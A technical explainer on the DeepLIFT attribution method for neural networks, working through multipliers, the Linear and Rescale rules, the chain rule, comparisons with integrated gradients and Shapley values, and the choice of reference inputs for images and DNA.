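# DeepLIFT: Multipliers and the Rescale and RevealCancel Rules

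## Scoring the inputs of a single prediction

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a neural network. Given a trained network and one input, such as an image or a DNA sequence, it assigns each part of the input (each pixel or letter) a number for how much that part contributed to the output. It measures contributions relative to the network's output on a neutral input that the user picks. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) gave the method its current form at Stanford University in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT belongs to a family of attribution methods that explain a trained network without changing it and differ in how they divide its output among the inputs.

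### Neurons, layers and logits

A neural network consists of many simple units, its neurons, in successive layers. A neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ first computes a weighted sum

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ are numbers that training has fixed. It then applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the sum. The result, $f(z)$, is the neuron's activation, and it serves in turn as an input to neurons in the next layer. (A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, does the same thing with one small set of weights that it reuses at every position.) Without $f$ the whole network would collapse into a single weighted sum, and attribution would be trivial, since each input would have contributed its own value times its weight. Most of the trouble comes from $f$.

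The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It is often the last step in a network that answers a yes-or-no question, where its output is interpreted as a probability. A network that chooses among several classes has one output unit per class and usually ends in a softmax, which turns the units' values $c_1, \dots, c_n$ into probabilities $e^{c_i} / \sum_j e^{c_j}$. The value of an output unit before the final sigmoid or softmax is its logit. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the constant cancels out of the fraction. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and so do logits of 3, 0 and −1.

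A single neuron is enough to make the main attribution methods disagree. Let it have two inputs, weights of 2 and 1, a bias of −3 and a ReLU:

$$y = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 3).$$

At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ the weighted sum is $4 + 3 - 3 = 4$, so $y = 4$. How much of that 4 came from $x_1$, and how much from $x_2$?

### Removing inputs, and differentiating

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the problem in general form. Given a network with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a target neuron $c$ with output $S_c(x)$, an attribution method assigns each input $x_i$ a number $R_i$, its contribution to $S_c(x)$. In classification, the target is usually the output unit of the correct class. For an image, these numbers have the same layout as the pixels, so one can draw them as a heatmap, with red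 for pixels that raised the output and blue for pixels that lowered it. The scores apply only to that image, since a pixel that matters a great deal in one photograph may have no effect in another.

The obvious way to score an input is to remove it and run the network again. In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero brings the weighted sum to 0, so $y$ falls by 4. Setting $x_2$ to zero brings the sum to 1, and $y$ falls by 3. The drops add up to 7, although the total to share out was only 4, because each input's effect depends on the other being present. This approach, called occlusion, is also slow, since every input (or patch of inputs) requires a separate run of the network. Ancona and colleagues mention a perturbation method of this kind that can take hours on one image, and show that heatmaps change visibly with the size of the patch.

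The gradient avoids the repeated runs. It is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, the rates at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In the example the gradient is the two weights, 2 and 1, because a ReLU has slope 1 where its sum is positive (and slope 0 where it is negative). In a deeper network, the chain rule multiplies all the weights and slopes of $f$ along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products over all paths. If $y$ fed into an output $t = 3y + 5$, the gradient of $t$ with respect to $x_1$ would be $3 \times 2 = 6$. Software works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and a single backward pass gives the derivative for every input.

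But the rate at which the output changes with an input is different from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues take a linear model of someone's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. Judged by the gradient, the second investment is far more important, because each unit of money in it returns ten. But if the person put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 came from the first. They call the gradient a local attribution, and they call an attribution global if it measures an input's effect against some baseline.

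Gradient × input is the simplest way to turn derivatives into scores for the inputs, multiplying each derivative by the value of its input. In the investment model this gives the right answer, 105,000 and 10,000. In the example neuron it gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$ for $x_2$, a total of 7. This exceeds the output by 3 because the bias, which belongs to neither input, lowered the output by that much. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the multiplication also implicitly measures every input against zero. The method has the gradient's weaknesses too, since the gradient vanishes where a unit's output is flat and jumps at the point where a ReLU switches on.

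### Averaging the gradient, and passing relevance back

Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a network $f$ the score of input $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

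With a baseline of zeros, $\alpha$ scales both inputs of the example together, so the weighted sum is $7\alpha - 3$. The sum is negative until $\alpha$ reaches $3/7$, and the gradient is zero up to that point. Over the remaining $4/7$ of the path, the gradient is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The scores are therefore $2 \times 2 \times 4/7 \approx 2.29$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times 1 \times 4/7 \approx 1.71$ for $x_2$. They add up to 4, the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at $x'$. Integrated gradients scores always add up to exactly this difference, a property called completeness.

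Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so the software averages the gradient at several points along the line. Each point requires another forward and backward pass, and using too few points leaves an error. With five evenly spaced points (at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9$), the example's ReLU is on at three of them. The scores are then 2.4 and 1.8, and their sum exceeds the correct total by 0.2.

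*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats the output value as "relevance" and distributes it backwards layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed to the next layer, while keeping the total the same. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP's widely used ε-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

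### The Shapley value

Game theory has an older answer to the problem of sharing out a joint result. In a cooperative game every set $S$ of players has a value $v(S)$, the amount that those players achieve (or the cost that they run up) without the rest. The Shapley value of a player is the player's average marginal effect over all orders in which the players can join the game. As a formula, with $N$ the set of all players and $|N|$ their number,

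$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is just the share of all orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before player $i$.

To use this on a network one treats the inputs as players, and one has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a version that they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent input takes its value from a baseline. So $v(S)$ is the network's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. In the example neuron, again with a baseline of zeros, the four values are

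- no inputs: $\max(0, -3) = 0$
- only $x_1$: $\max(0, 4 - 3) = 1$
- only $x_2$: $\max(0, 3 - 3) = 0$
- both: $4$

If $x_1$ joins first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ then adds 3. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds 0 and $x_1$ then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$, which sum to 4. Occlusion's scores of 4 and 3 sum to 7 because each is the input's effect when it joins last.

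These Shapley values differ slightly from the integrated-gradients scores of 2.29 and 1.71, although both pairs add up to 4 and use the same baseline. Integrated gradients increases the inputs together, whereas the Shapley calculation switches them on one at a time. Nothing about the neuron makes either procedure preferable.

The Shapley value has a uniqueness theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) consider explanations that consist of a starting value plus one fixed number for each input that is present. They show that only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once. Local accuracy requires the explanation to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires an absent input to get zero. Consistency requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input's marginal effect grows or stays the same, whichever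 other inputs are present.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem settles less than it appears to, because it applies only after someone has chosen $v$. Lundberg and Lee's choice, which they call SHAP values, takes $v(S)$ to be the expected output given the inputs in $S$, so the scores depend on the distribution of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a version of this choice based on the training data on a linear model that predicted the course of diabetes and used only three of its ten features. It gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. The objection seems right, so a claim to compute or approximate "the" Shapley value is incomplete without an explanation of how absent inputs are handled.

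The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The formula runs over every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each input added, reaching $2^{784}$ for a small grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) describes sampling orders of adding the inputs at random instead of listing them all, but every sampled order still takes many runs of the network.

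### What DeepLIFT changes, and where it came from

Like the gradient, DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it uses finite changes from a reference input instead of infinitesimal ones. It computes the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on the reference input, then uses these differences to attribute the change in the output back to the inputs. A unit can therefore receive credit even when its gradient is zero.

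The method went through two versions. Shrikumar, Greenside, Kundaje and Anna Shcherbina posted a preprint in 2016 with tests on natural images and genomic data. It had one rule for weighted sums and one for nonlinear units, now known as the Rescale rule, which gives each unit a single ratio of output change to input change. Later that year, Lundberg and Lee connected the preprint with game theory by observing that DeepLIFT's scores can be read as Shapley values for a linearised version of the network, with the reference input used in place of the average input. They also called its rules for nonlinear units "intuitive, but arbitrary", and argued that the Shapley value could supply a principled choice for each type of unit.

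Shrikumar and colleagues published the current form of DeepLIFT in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017. They credit Lundberg and Lee with the link to Shapley values and add a second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. They present it as a better approximation of the Shapley value. The Rescale rule remained an alternative, and some networks in the 2017 experiments use one rule in some layers and the other elsewhere. The name DeepLIFT alone therefore does not specify how the scores are calculated. For instance, Ancona and colleagues' proofs about DeepLIFT cover only the Rescale rule.

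## Differences from a reference, multipliers and their chain rule

The Rescale and RevealCancel rules each handle one nonlinear unit at a time. The rest of DeepLIFT follows the same scheme under both: it compares activations, shares out their differences and carries the results back through the network. A small network with two inputs is enough to follow each step by hand:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

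Suppose the actual input is $(2, 1)$ and the user has picked $(0, 0)$ as the reference input.

### Differences and contribution scores

A neuron's reference activation is the value it takes when the network runs on the reference input. The user chooses only that input, and an ordinary forward pass then fixes the reference activation of every other neuron. The difference-from-reference of a neuron $t$ is its actual activation minus its reference activation $t^0$:

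$$\Delta t = t - t^0.$$

For the example, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ standing for the weighted sums inside the two ReLUs, the two forward passes give these values:

| Neuron | On the reference $(0,0)$ | On the input $(2,1)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1 = \max(0, z_1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
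| $h_2 = \max(0, z_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = 2h_1 - h_2$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

DeepLIFT explains the 3 in the bottom right corner, which is the change in output between the two passes. If the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ feed into a target neuron $t$, it gives each of them a contribution score $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, the share of $\Delta t$ that it credits to $\Delta x_i$. The scores have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

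DeepLIFT requires the inputs' contributions to sum to the output's difference from its reference. This requirement, called summation-to-delta, is the same as the completeness of integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues justify it partly by noting that a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the effects of small changes in its inputs add up to approximately the total change.

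The requirement applies only to a set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute the target $t$, meaning that their activations together determine $t$ but would not if any neuron were left out. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the method's preprint, calls such a set "minimally sufficient".

The example shows why both halves of the condition matter. The output is a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which changed by 2 and 1, so $h_1$ contributed $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $h_2$ contributed $-1$, for a total change of 3. The score of $h_1$ alone is too large because $h_1$ is not sufficient to compute $y$. Adding the score of $x_1$ to those of $h_1$ and $h_2$ would count its influence twice, because $x_1$ affects the output only through the two hidden units. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ form another valid set, and their scores must also add up to 3, so each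 layer's scores account for the whole change in the output.

### Multipliers

The multiplier is the contribution score per unit of change in the input:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues compare the multiplier to a partial derivative taken over finite changes. Unlike a derivative, it also depends on the reference, so changing the reference can change the multiplier even when the network and input stay the same.

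Multipliers are only loosely analogous to partial derivatives. The network and the input completely determine a partial derivative, but a multiplier is undefined until a rule specifies how much of $\Delta t$ to credit to each input.

For a unit with just one input there is nothing to decide. Summation-to-delta gives that input the whole change, so $C_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \Delta t$ and the only possible multiplier is $\Delta t / \Delta x$. In the example, the ReLU that turns $z_1$ into $h_1$ has the multiplier $2/3$, and the ReLU that turns $z_2$ into $h_2$ has the multiplier $1/1 = 1$. (RevealCancel gets around this by counting the positive and negative parts of the change as two inputs.)

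For a unit with several inputs, the same division gives the wrong answer. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining vision models through concepts, defines the multiplier between any two neurons in neighbouring layers as the change in the upper one divided by the change in the lower one. Since $z_1$ changed by 3, this would give $3/2$ for $x_1$ and $3/1$ for $x_2$. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs gives each input a contribution of 3, for a total of 6, although $z_1$ changed by only 3. *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs* (2024) uses the weight as the multiplier in a linear layer, and the ratio of the changes only at a nonlinear activation with one input.

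### The Linear rule, and what happens to the bias

That the weight is the right multiplier for a weighted sum follows from subtracting one forward pass from the other. If $t = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then on the reference input $t^0 = b + \sum_i w_i x_i^0$, and the difference is

$$\Delta t = \sum_i w_i (x_i - x_i^0) = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta x_i.$$

The Linear rule scores each input by its term in this sum, so $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = w_i \Delta x_i$. Dividing by $\Delta x_i$ gives the multiplier $m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = w_i$.

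Summation-to-delta alone would also allow other divisions, such as giving all 3 units of $\Delta z_1$ to $x_1$. But the inputs of a weighted sum don't interact. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 raises $z_1$ by 2 whether $x_2$ is 0 or 1, so switching the inputs on one at a time gives $x_1$ the same contribution in any order. The term $w_i \Delta x_i$ is therefore also the Shapley value of input $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from its average value. The Linear rule gives the same scores when the reference input consists of the averages. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out that the rule is exact for a network made only of weighted sums.

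The bias $b$ has the same value in both passes, so it cancels in the subtraction and DeepLIFT gives it no score. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that taking differences stops the bias from absorbing relevance, as it can in LRP, and so makes the decomposition of the output difference exact.

The cancellation depends on taking all the reference activations from a single forward pass. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero. Fixing the reference activation of $z_1$ at zero in the example makes its difference $2 - 0 = 2$, while the inputs' weighted changes still sum to $2 + 1 = 3$. The mismatch is the bias of −1. With the true reference activation of −1, the difference is $2 - (-1) = 3$, which equals the sum of the weighted changes.

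The bias gets no score, but it affects the scores of both inputs because it sets where the ReLU switches on, and hence how much of the change in $z_1$ reaches $h_1$. Without the bias of −1, $h_1$ would rise from 0 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2, and its multiplier would be 1 instead of $2/3$.

### The chain rule for multipliers

The rules so far cover neurons that connect directly. To get from the inputs to an output several layers away, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each route and adds up the routes. For inputs $x_i$, a hidden layer of units $h_j$ and a target $t$,

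$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}.$$

This has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives. Whether it can serve here depends on whether scores calculated this way still add up to $\Delta t$, given that the scores within each step do. They do, and the proof takes one line:

$$\sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t} \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}\, \Delta h_j = \Delta t.$$

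The left-hand side is the sum of the inputs' scores. The first equality applies the chain rule and swaps the order of the two sums. The second holds because the inputs' scores for each $h_j$ add up to $\Delta h_j$, and the third because the hidden units' scores for $t$ add up to $\Delta t$. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to a network of any depth. If a connection skips the hidden layer, one can add a unit to that layer that copies the value the connection carries, with a multiplier of 1, and the same proof applies.

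The proof uses only the fact that the scores add up at each step, not any property of weights or ReLUs. One can therefore change the rule for some type of unit, or use different rules in different layers, and the scores at the inputs will still add up to the change in the output, as long as each rule makes the scores add up at its own step.

### The algorithm, worked by hand

Everything is now in place for the full calculation:

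1. Run the network forward on the reference input and store every activation.
2. Run it forward on the actual input and subtract, which gives every difference-from-reference.
3. Start at the target with a multiplier of 1 and work backwards layer by layer, using the Linear rule at weighted sums, the chosen nonlinear rule elsewhere, and the chain rule to combine them.
4. Multiply each input's multiplier by that input's difference-from-reference.

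The table above holds the results of the first two steps for the example. Going backwards, the weights of the last layer give $h_1$ a multiplier of 2 and $h_2$ a multiplier of −1 with respect to $y$. The ReLUs have multipliers of $2/3$ and 1, so $z_1$ gets $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and $z_2$ gets $1 \times (-1) = -1$. The first input enters both sums with a weight of 1, while the second enters $z_1$ with a weight of 1 and $z_2$ with a weight of −1. Their multipliers are

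$$m_{\Delta x_1 \Delta y} = 1 \cdot \tfrac{4}{3} + 1 \cdot (-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad m_{\Delta x_2 \Delta y} = 1 \cdot \tfrac{4}{3} + (-1) \cdot (-1) = \tfrac{7}{3}.$$

The inputs changed by 2 and 1, so the scores are $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac{7}{3}$ for $x_2$. They add up to 3, the change in the output, as DeepLIFT requires.

The larger input, $x_1$, gets the smaller score because it contributes $\tfrac{8}{3}$ through $h_1$ but $-2$ through $h_2$, which lowers the output. The second input contributes $\tfrac{4}{3}$ through $h_1$ and another 1 by reducing $h_2$. Gradient × input gives 2 and 3 for the same case, and the bias again makes the total too high, this time by 2.

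The multipliers are specific to this input. At $(1, 2)$, with the same reference, $z_2$ falls to −1 and $h_2$ stays at zero, so both inputs get a multiplier of $\tfrac{4}{3}$. Their scores are then $\tfrac{4}{3}$ and $\tfrac{8}{3}$, which add up to the output of 4.

The preprint gives a numerical reason for passing back multipliers instead of scores in the third step. Take a sum $s = x_1 - x_2$ that feeds an output $t = 3s$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The sum doesn't change, so its score for $t$ is zero, and finding $x_1$'s share of that score means dividing by $\Delta s = 0$. The multipliers for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still 3 and −3, which give the inputs scores of 3 and −3. Division can still be a problem at a nonlinear unit whose input has hardly changed, because $\Delta t/\Delta x$ then has a small denominator, so the software uses the ordinary derivative there.

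Working backwards also reduces the computation. *A Differential Geometric View and Explainability of GNN on Evolving Graphs* writes the chain rule for a network of many layers as a nested sum over all the routes from an input to the output. With five hidden layers of 100 units each, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, routes from each input. The backward pass avoids listing them by computing each unit's multiplier once and reusing it for every route through that unit. It takes about as much computation as the backward pass for a gradient.

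DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass to explain one image, however many pixels the image has. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and reported that it needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. If many images share the same reference, DeepLIFT runs the reference pass only once, but averaging the scores over several references repeats the backward pass for each one. Each additional output to be explained also needs its own backward pass.

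Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to computing a gradient by backpropagation, with the slope of each nonlinear unit replaced by the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, and then multiplying by the input's difference from the reference. Software that already computes gradients therefore needs only a different slope at the nonlinear units. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does this for functions such as the exponential by substituting the ratio during the backward pass and leaving the forward value unchanged.

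### Other ways to share the same total

The proof of the chain rule establishes that it is consistent with summation-to-delta. It doesn't establish that the chain rule is the only way to combine scores across layers, and it isn't. Shrikumar and colleagues are careful about this in 2017, presenting the rule as a definition that is "consistent with" the property. In the preprint the assumption was more visible. There, the contributions had to satisfy a second property alongside summation-to-delta, called linear composition:

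$$C_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \sum_{j} \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta h_j}}{\Delta h_j}\, C_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}.$$

In words, if $x$ accounts for a fraction of the change in a unit $h_j$, it gets the same fraction of $h_j$'s credit. If we write every score as a multiplier times a difference and divide both sides by $\Delta x$, we get the chain rule, so the two assumptions are equivalent. In the example, $x_1$ accounts for 2 of the 3 units of change in $z_1$, so it gets two thirds of $z_1$'s credit of 4 for the output.

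That is a reasonable way to pass credit on, but other ways also reach the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of alternatives called path methods. Each one picks a path from the reference input to the actual input and adds up the gradient along it, and every path gives scores that satisfy completeness. In the example, suppose the path first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2 and then raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1. At the corner $(2, 0)$ the hidden units are 1 and 2 and the output is still 0, so $x_1$ gets nothing and $x_2$ gets all 3. The path that raises $x_2$ first passes through $(0, 1)$, where the output is also 0, so it gives all 3 to $x_1$. Averaging the two orders gives the Baseline Shapley values, 1.5 each. All three divisions add up to 3, as does DeepLIFT's $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{7}{3})$.

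DeepLIFT's scores differ from the Shapley values here even though each step of the calculation agrees with them. The Linear rule gives Shapley values for the weighted sums, and a ReLU with one input has only one possible score. The difference comes entirely from chaining the steps together. When both inputs move, two thirds of the change in $z_1$ reaches $h_1$, and DeepLIFT applies that fraction to each input. But when $x_1$ moves alone, $z_1$ goes from −1 to 1 and only half the change reaches $h_1$, and when $x_2$ moves alone, $z_1$ goes from −1 to 0 and none of it does. Unlike DeepLIFT, the Shapley calculation runs the network on these mixed inputs.

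Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP method has the same limit. It keeps DeepLIFT's chain rule but derives each component's multiplier from that component's SHAP values, which gives a principled choice even for units with several inputs, such as those that take a maximum. The last step, from the chained multipliers to the scores of the whole network, is still an approximation, and better rules for the individual units can't change that.

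Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences, and Ancona and colleagues agree. The derivative of the output with respect to an input does not depend on how the hidden layers compute that output, and applying the chain rule through them must give the same number. In a network with a single input, the problem can't arise because summation-to-delta fixes the multiplier at $\Delta t / \Delta x$ whatever the hidden layers are. With two or more inputs, the scores can depend on how the hidden layers carry out the calculation, so two networks that give the same output for every input may get different DeepLIFT scores.

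## Choosing the reference input

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the output's difference-from-reference, so the choice of reference determines which difference they explain. If a model predicts a high risk of death for a 74-year-old man, one can ask why his risk is higher than the average adult's, or why it is higher than that of other men his age. Age will matter much more in the answer to the first question.

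### One input, four references

Take again the neuron $y = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at the input $(2, 3)$. Against the reference $(0, 0)$ its weighted sum rises by 7 and its output by 4, so each input's score is $4/7$ of its weighted change of 4 or 3, which gives 2.29 and 1.71. The same calculation with three other references gives

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
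|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 2.29 | 1.71 | 4 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $(3, 1)$ | 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

None of these rows is a mistake. The reference $(2, 0)$ has the same $x_1$ as the input, so $x_1$ cannot explain any of the difference. The reference $(3, 1)$ already produces an output of 4, and the scores reflect that a lower $x_1$ took away exactly what a higher $x_2$ added. (The weighted sum doesn't change in this case, so the ReLU's ordinary slope of 1 serves as its multiplier.)

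Shrikumar and colleagues consider the choice of reference critical and suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They expect the answer to come from domain knowledge, and they list how to compute a good reference from data among their open questions.

### All zeros

For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the DeepLIFT paper uses a reference of all zeros because zero is the background value. The scores then explain what the pen strokes add to a blank image. But many image models subtract the average colour from every picture, so an all-zero input is a uniform picture in that colour. In a table of medical data, a zero might stand for a blood pressure that no living patient has. Koenen and Wright warn that zero need not be neutral for the prediction and can lie outside the range of the data.

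A reference of zeros also gives a score of zero to any input that is itself zero, however much the network relies on it, because an input's score is its multiplier times its difference-from-reference. This is harmless if zero means that nothing is there and the user only wants to know about what is present. It is misleading when the absence of something is evidence. For example, the open left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but with a blank reference those empty pixels get a score of zero.

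Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested how the reference affects DeepLIFT scores on a network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with 75.56% accuracy. They compared the scores against one all-black image with the average of the scores against 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels received very little credit with the black reference, even though the pictures contained many of them, and a large share with the training images. The low scores follow from the arithmetic, because DeepLIFT multiplies each pixel's difference from the reference by its multiplier, and dark pixels differ little from black. A white reference would cause the same problem for white pixels. The claim that the dark pixels deserved more credit rests on the researchers' visual judgement, since nobody knows the correct scores.

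### References for DNA

A network that reads DNA usually receives four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An all-zero input therefore represents a sequence with no letters. In the preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues addressed this by normalising the first layer's weights so that its activation on an all-zero input equals its average activation over the four letters. In 2017 they used the expected frequency of each letter as the reference, which in their simulated data was 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G.

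Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for an A at some position and 1 for any other letter. With an all-zeros reference and no normalisation, an A scores 2 and a C scores 1. The frequency reference gives the unit an activation of $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.3$, so after summing the contributions of the four one-hot entries at the position, an A scores 0.7 and a C scores −0.3. These scores are more useful because every sequence has some letter there, and a C activates the unit less than expected by chance. The drawback is that no real sequence has three tenths of an A, so training included no inputs like this reference.

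The alternative is to shuffle the sequence several times, score the original against each shuffled copy and average the scores. A plain shuffle keeps the length and the number of each letter but destroys the order, and with it any motif (a short pattern such as GATA to which a protein binds), unless the motif reappears by chance. The scores therefore reflect how the order of the letters affects the output, beyond the effect of their proportions. If a network responded only to the share of G and C in the sequence, every shuffled copy would give the same output as the original and the scores would add up to zero.

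A stricter shuffle also preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. The sequence AGATACA contains the pairs AG, GA, AT, TA, AC and CA. ATAGACA has the same six pairs in another order but no longer contains GATA. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) traces the procedure to Altschul and Erickson in 1985, who showed that it preserves the pair frequencies exactly, not just on average. Pairs matter because neighbouring letters in a genome are not independent. In human DNA, for example, a C followed by a G is much rarer than the frequencies of the two letters would suggest. Plain shuffling creates too many CG pairs, and the network's response to them would affect the scores.

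A single shuffled copy is not enough in either case. With the frequencies above, a plain shuffle leaves the original letter at about 26% of the positions ($0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2$), and these positions get a score of zero in that comparison. Averaging over several copies lets them get scores from the copies where their letter differs.

### Averaging, and DeepSHAP

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee gave the reference a statistical meaning by simplifying the expected outputs behind their SHAP values. They first assume that the inputs are independent, so the unknown inputs can be filled in without regard to the known ones. They then assume that the model is linear, so its average output equals its output on the average input. Under these assumptions, each unknown input can be set to its average, which makes the average input the natural reference for DeepLIFT. The 2017 version of Deep SHAP uses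 this reference, and *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* does the same, with averages taken from the training data.

The second assumption fails even for the single neuron. The neuron outputs 0 on the reference $(0, 0)$ and 3 on the reference $(2, 2)$, an average of 1.5, but it outputs 0 on the average reference, $(1, 1)$.

Chen and colleagues drop this assumption. They introduced a background distribution in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) and give the full argument in the 2021 paper. Instead of averaging the references, they score the input against each reference $b$ in a background set $D$ and average the scores:

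$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{b \in D} \phi_i(x, b).$$

Summation-to-delta implies that the averaged scores add up to the output on $x$ minus the average output over the background set. For the neuron, the scores are 2.29 and 1.71 with reference $(0, 0)$, and 0 and 1 with reference $(2, 2)$. Averaging each input's scores gives 1.14 and 1.36, which add up to $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. The scores with the single reference $(1, 1)$ were 2 and 2.

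The average estimates what Chen and colleagues call the interventional Shapley value. In the game for this value, $v(S)$ is the network's average output when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others take their values from a random member of $D$. So $v$ is an average of games, one for each reference. The Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values, because the formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$ with fixed weights. Averaging over references is therefore exact if the scores against each reference are exact Baseline Shapley values.

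DeepLIFT's scores generally aren't Baseline Shapley values. The neuron's Baseline Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5 against the reference $(0, 0)$, and 0 and 1 against $(2, 2)$. The exact average is therefore 1.25 for each input, compared with DeepLIFT's 1.14 and 1.36. Adding more references reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove this difference.

The interventional value also differs from the SHAP values Lundberg and Lee originally defined, unless the inputs are independent. It fills in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, so it can combine an adult's height with an infant's weight. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule never runs the network on such mixtures, but the quantity it approximates depends on the network's output on them.

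### Chaining scores through several models

The chain rule also works when the steps are separate models. Chen and colleagues' version passes scores through neural networks, linear models and ensembles of decision trees, again provided the scores add up at each step.

Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. An applicant's credit score is 100 points above the reference applicant's, and those points account for 0.2 of the change in the bank model's output, or 0.002 per point. If the credit company's explanation attributes 75 of the 100 points to payment history, payment history accounts for 0.15 of the change in the bank model's output. Neither company has to show the other its model, but they have to agree on the reference applicants.

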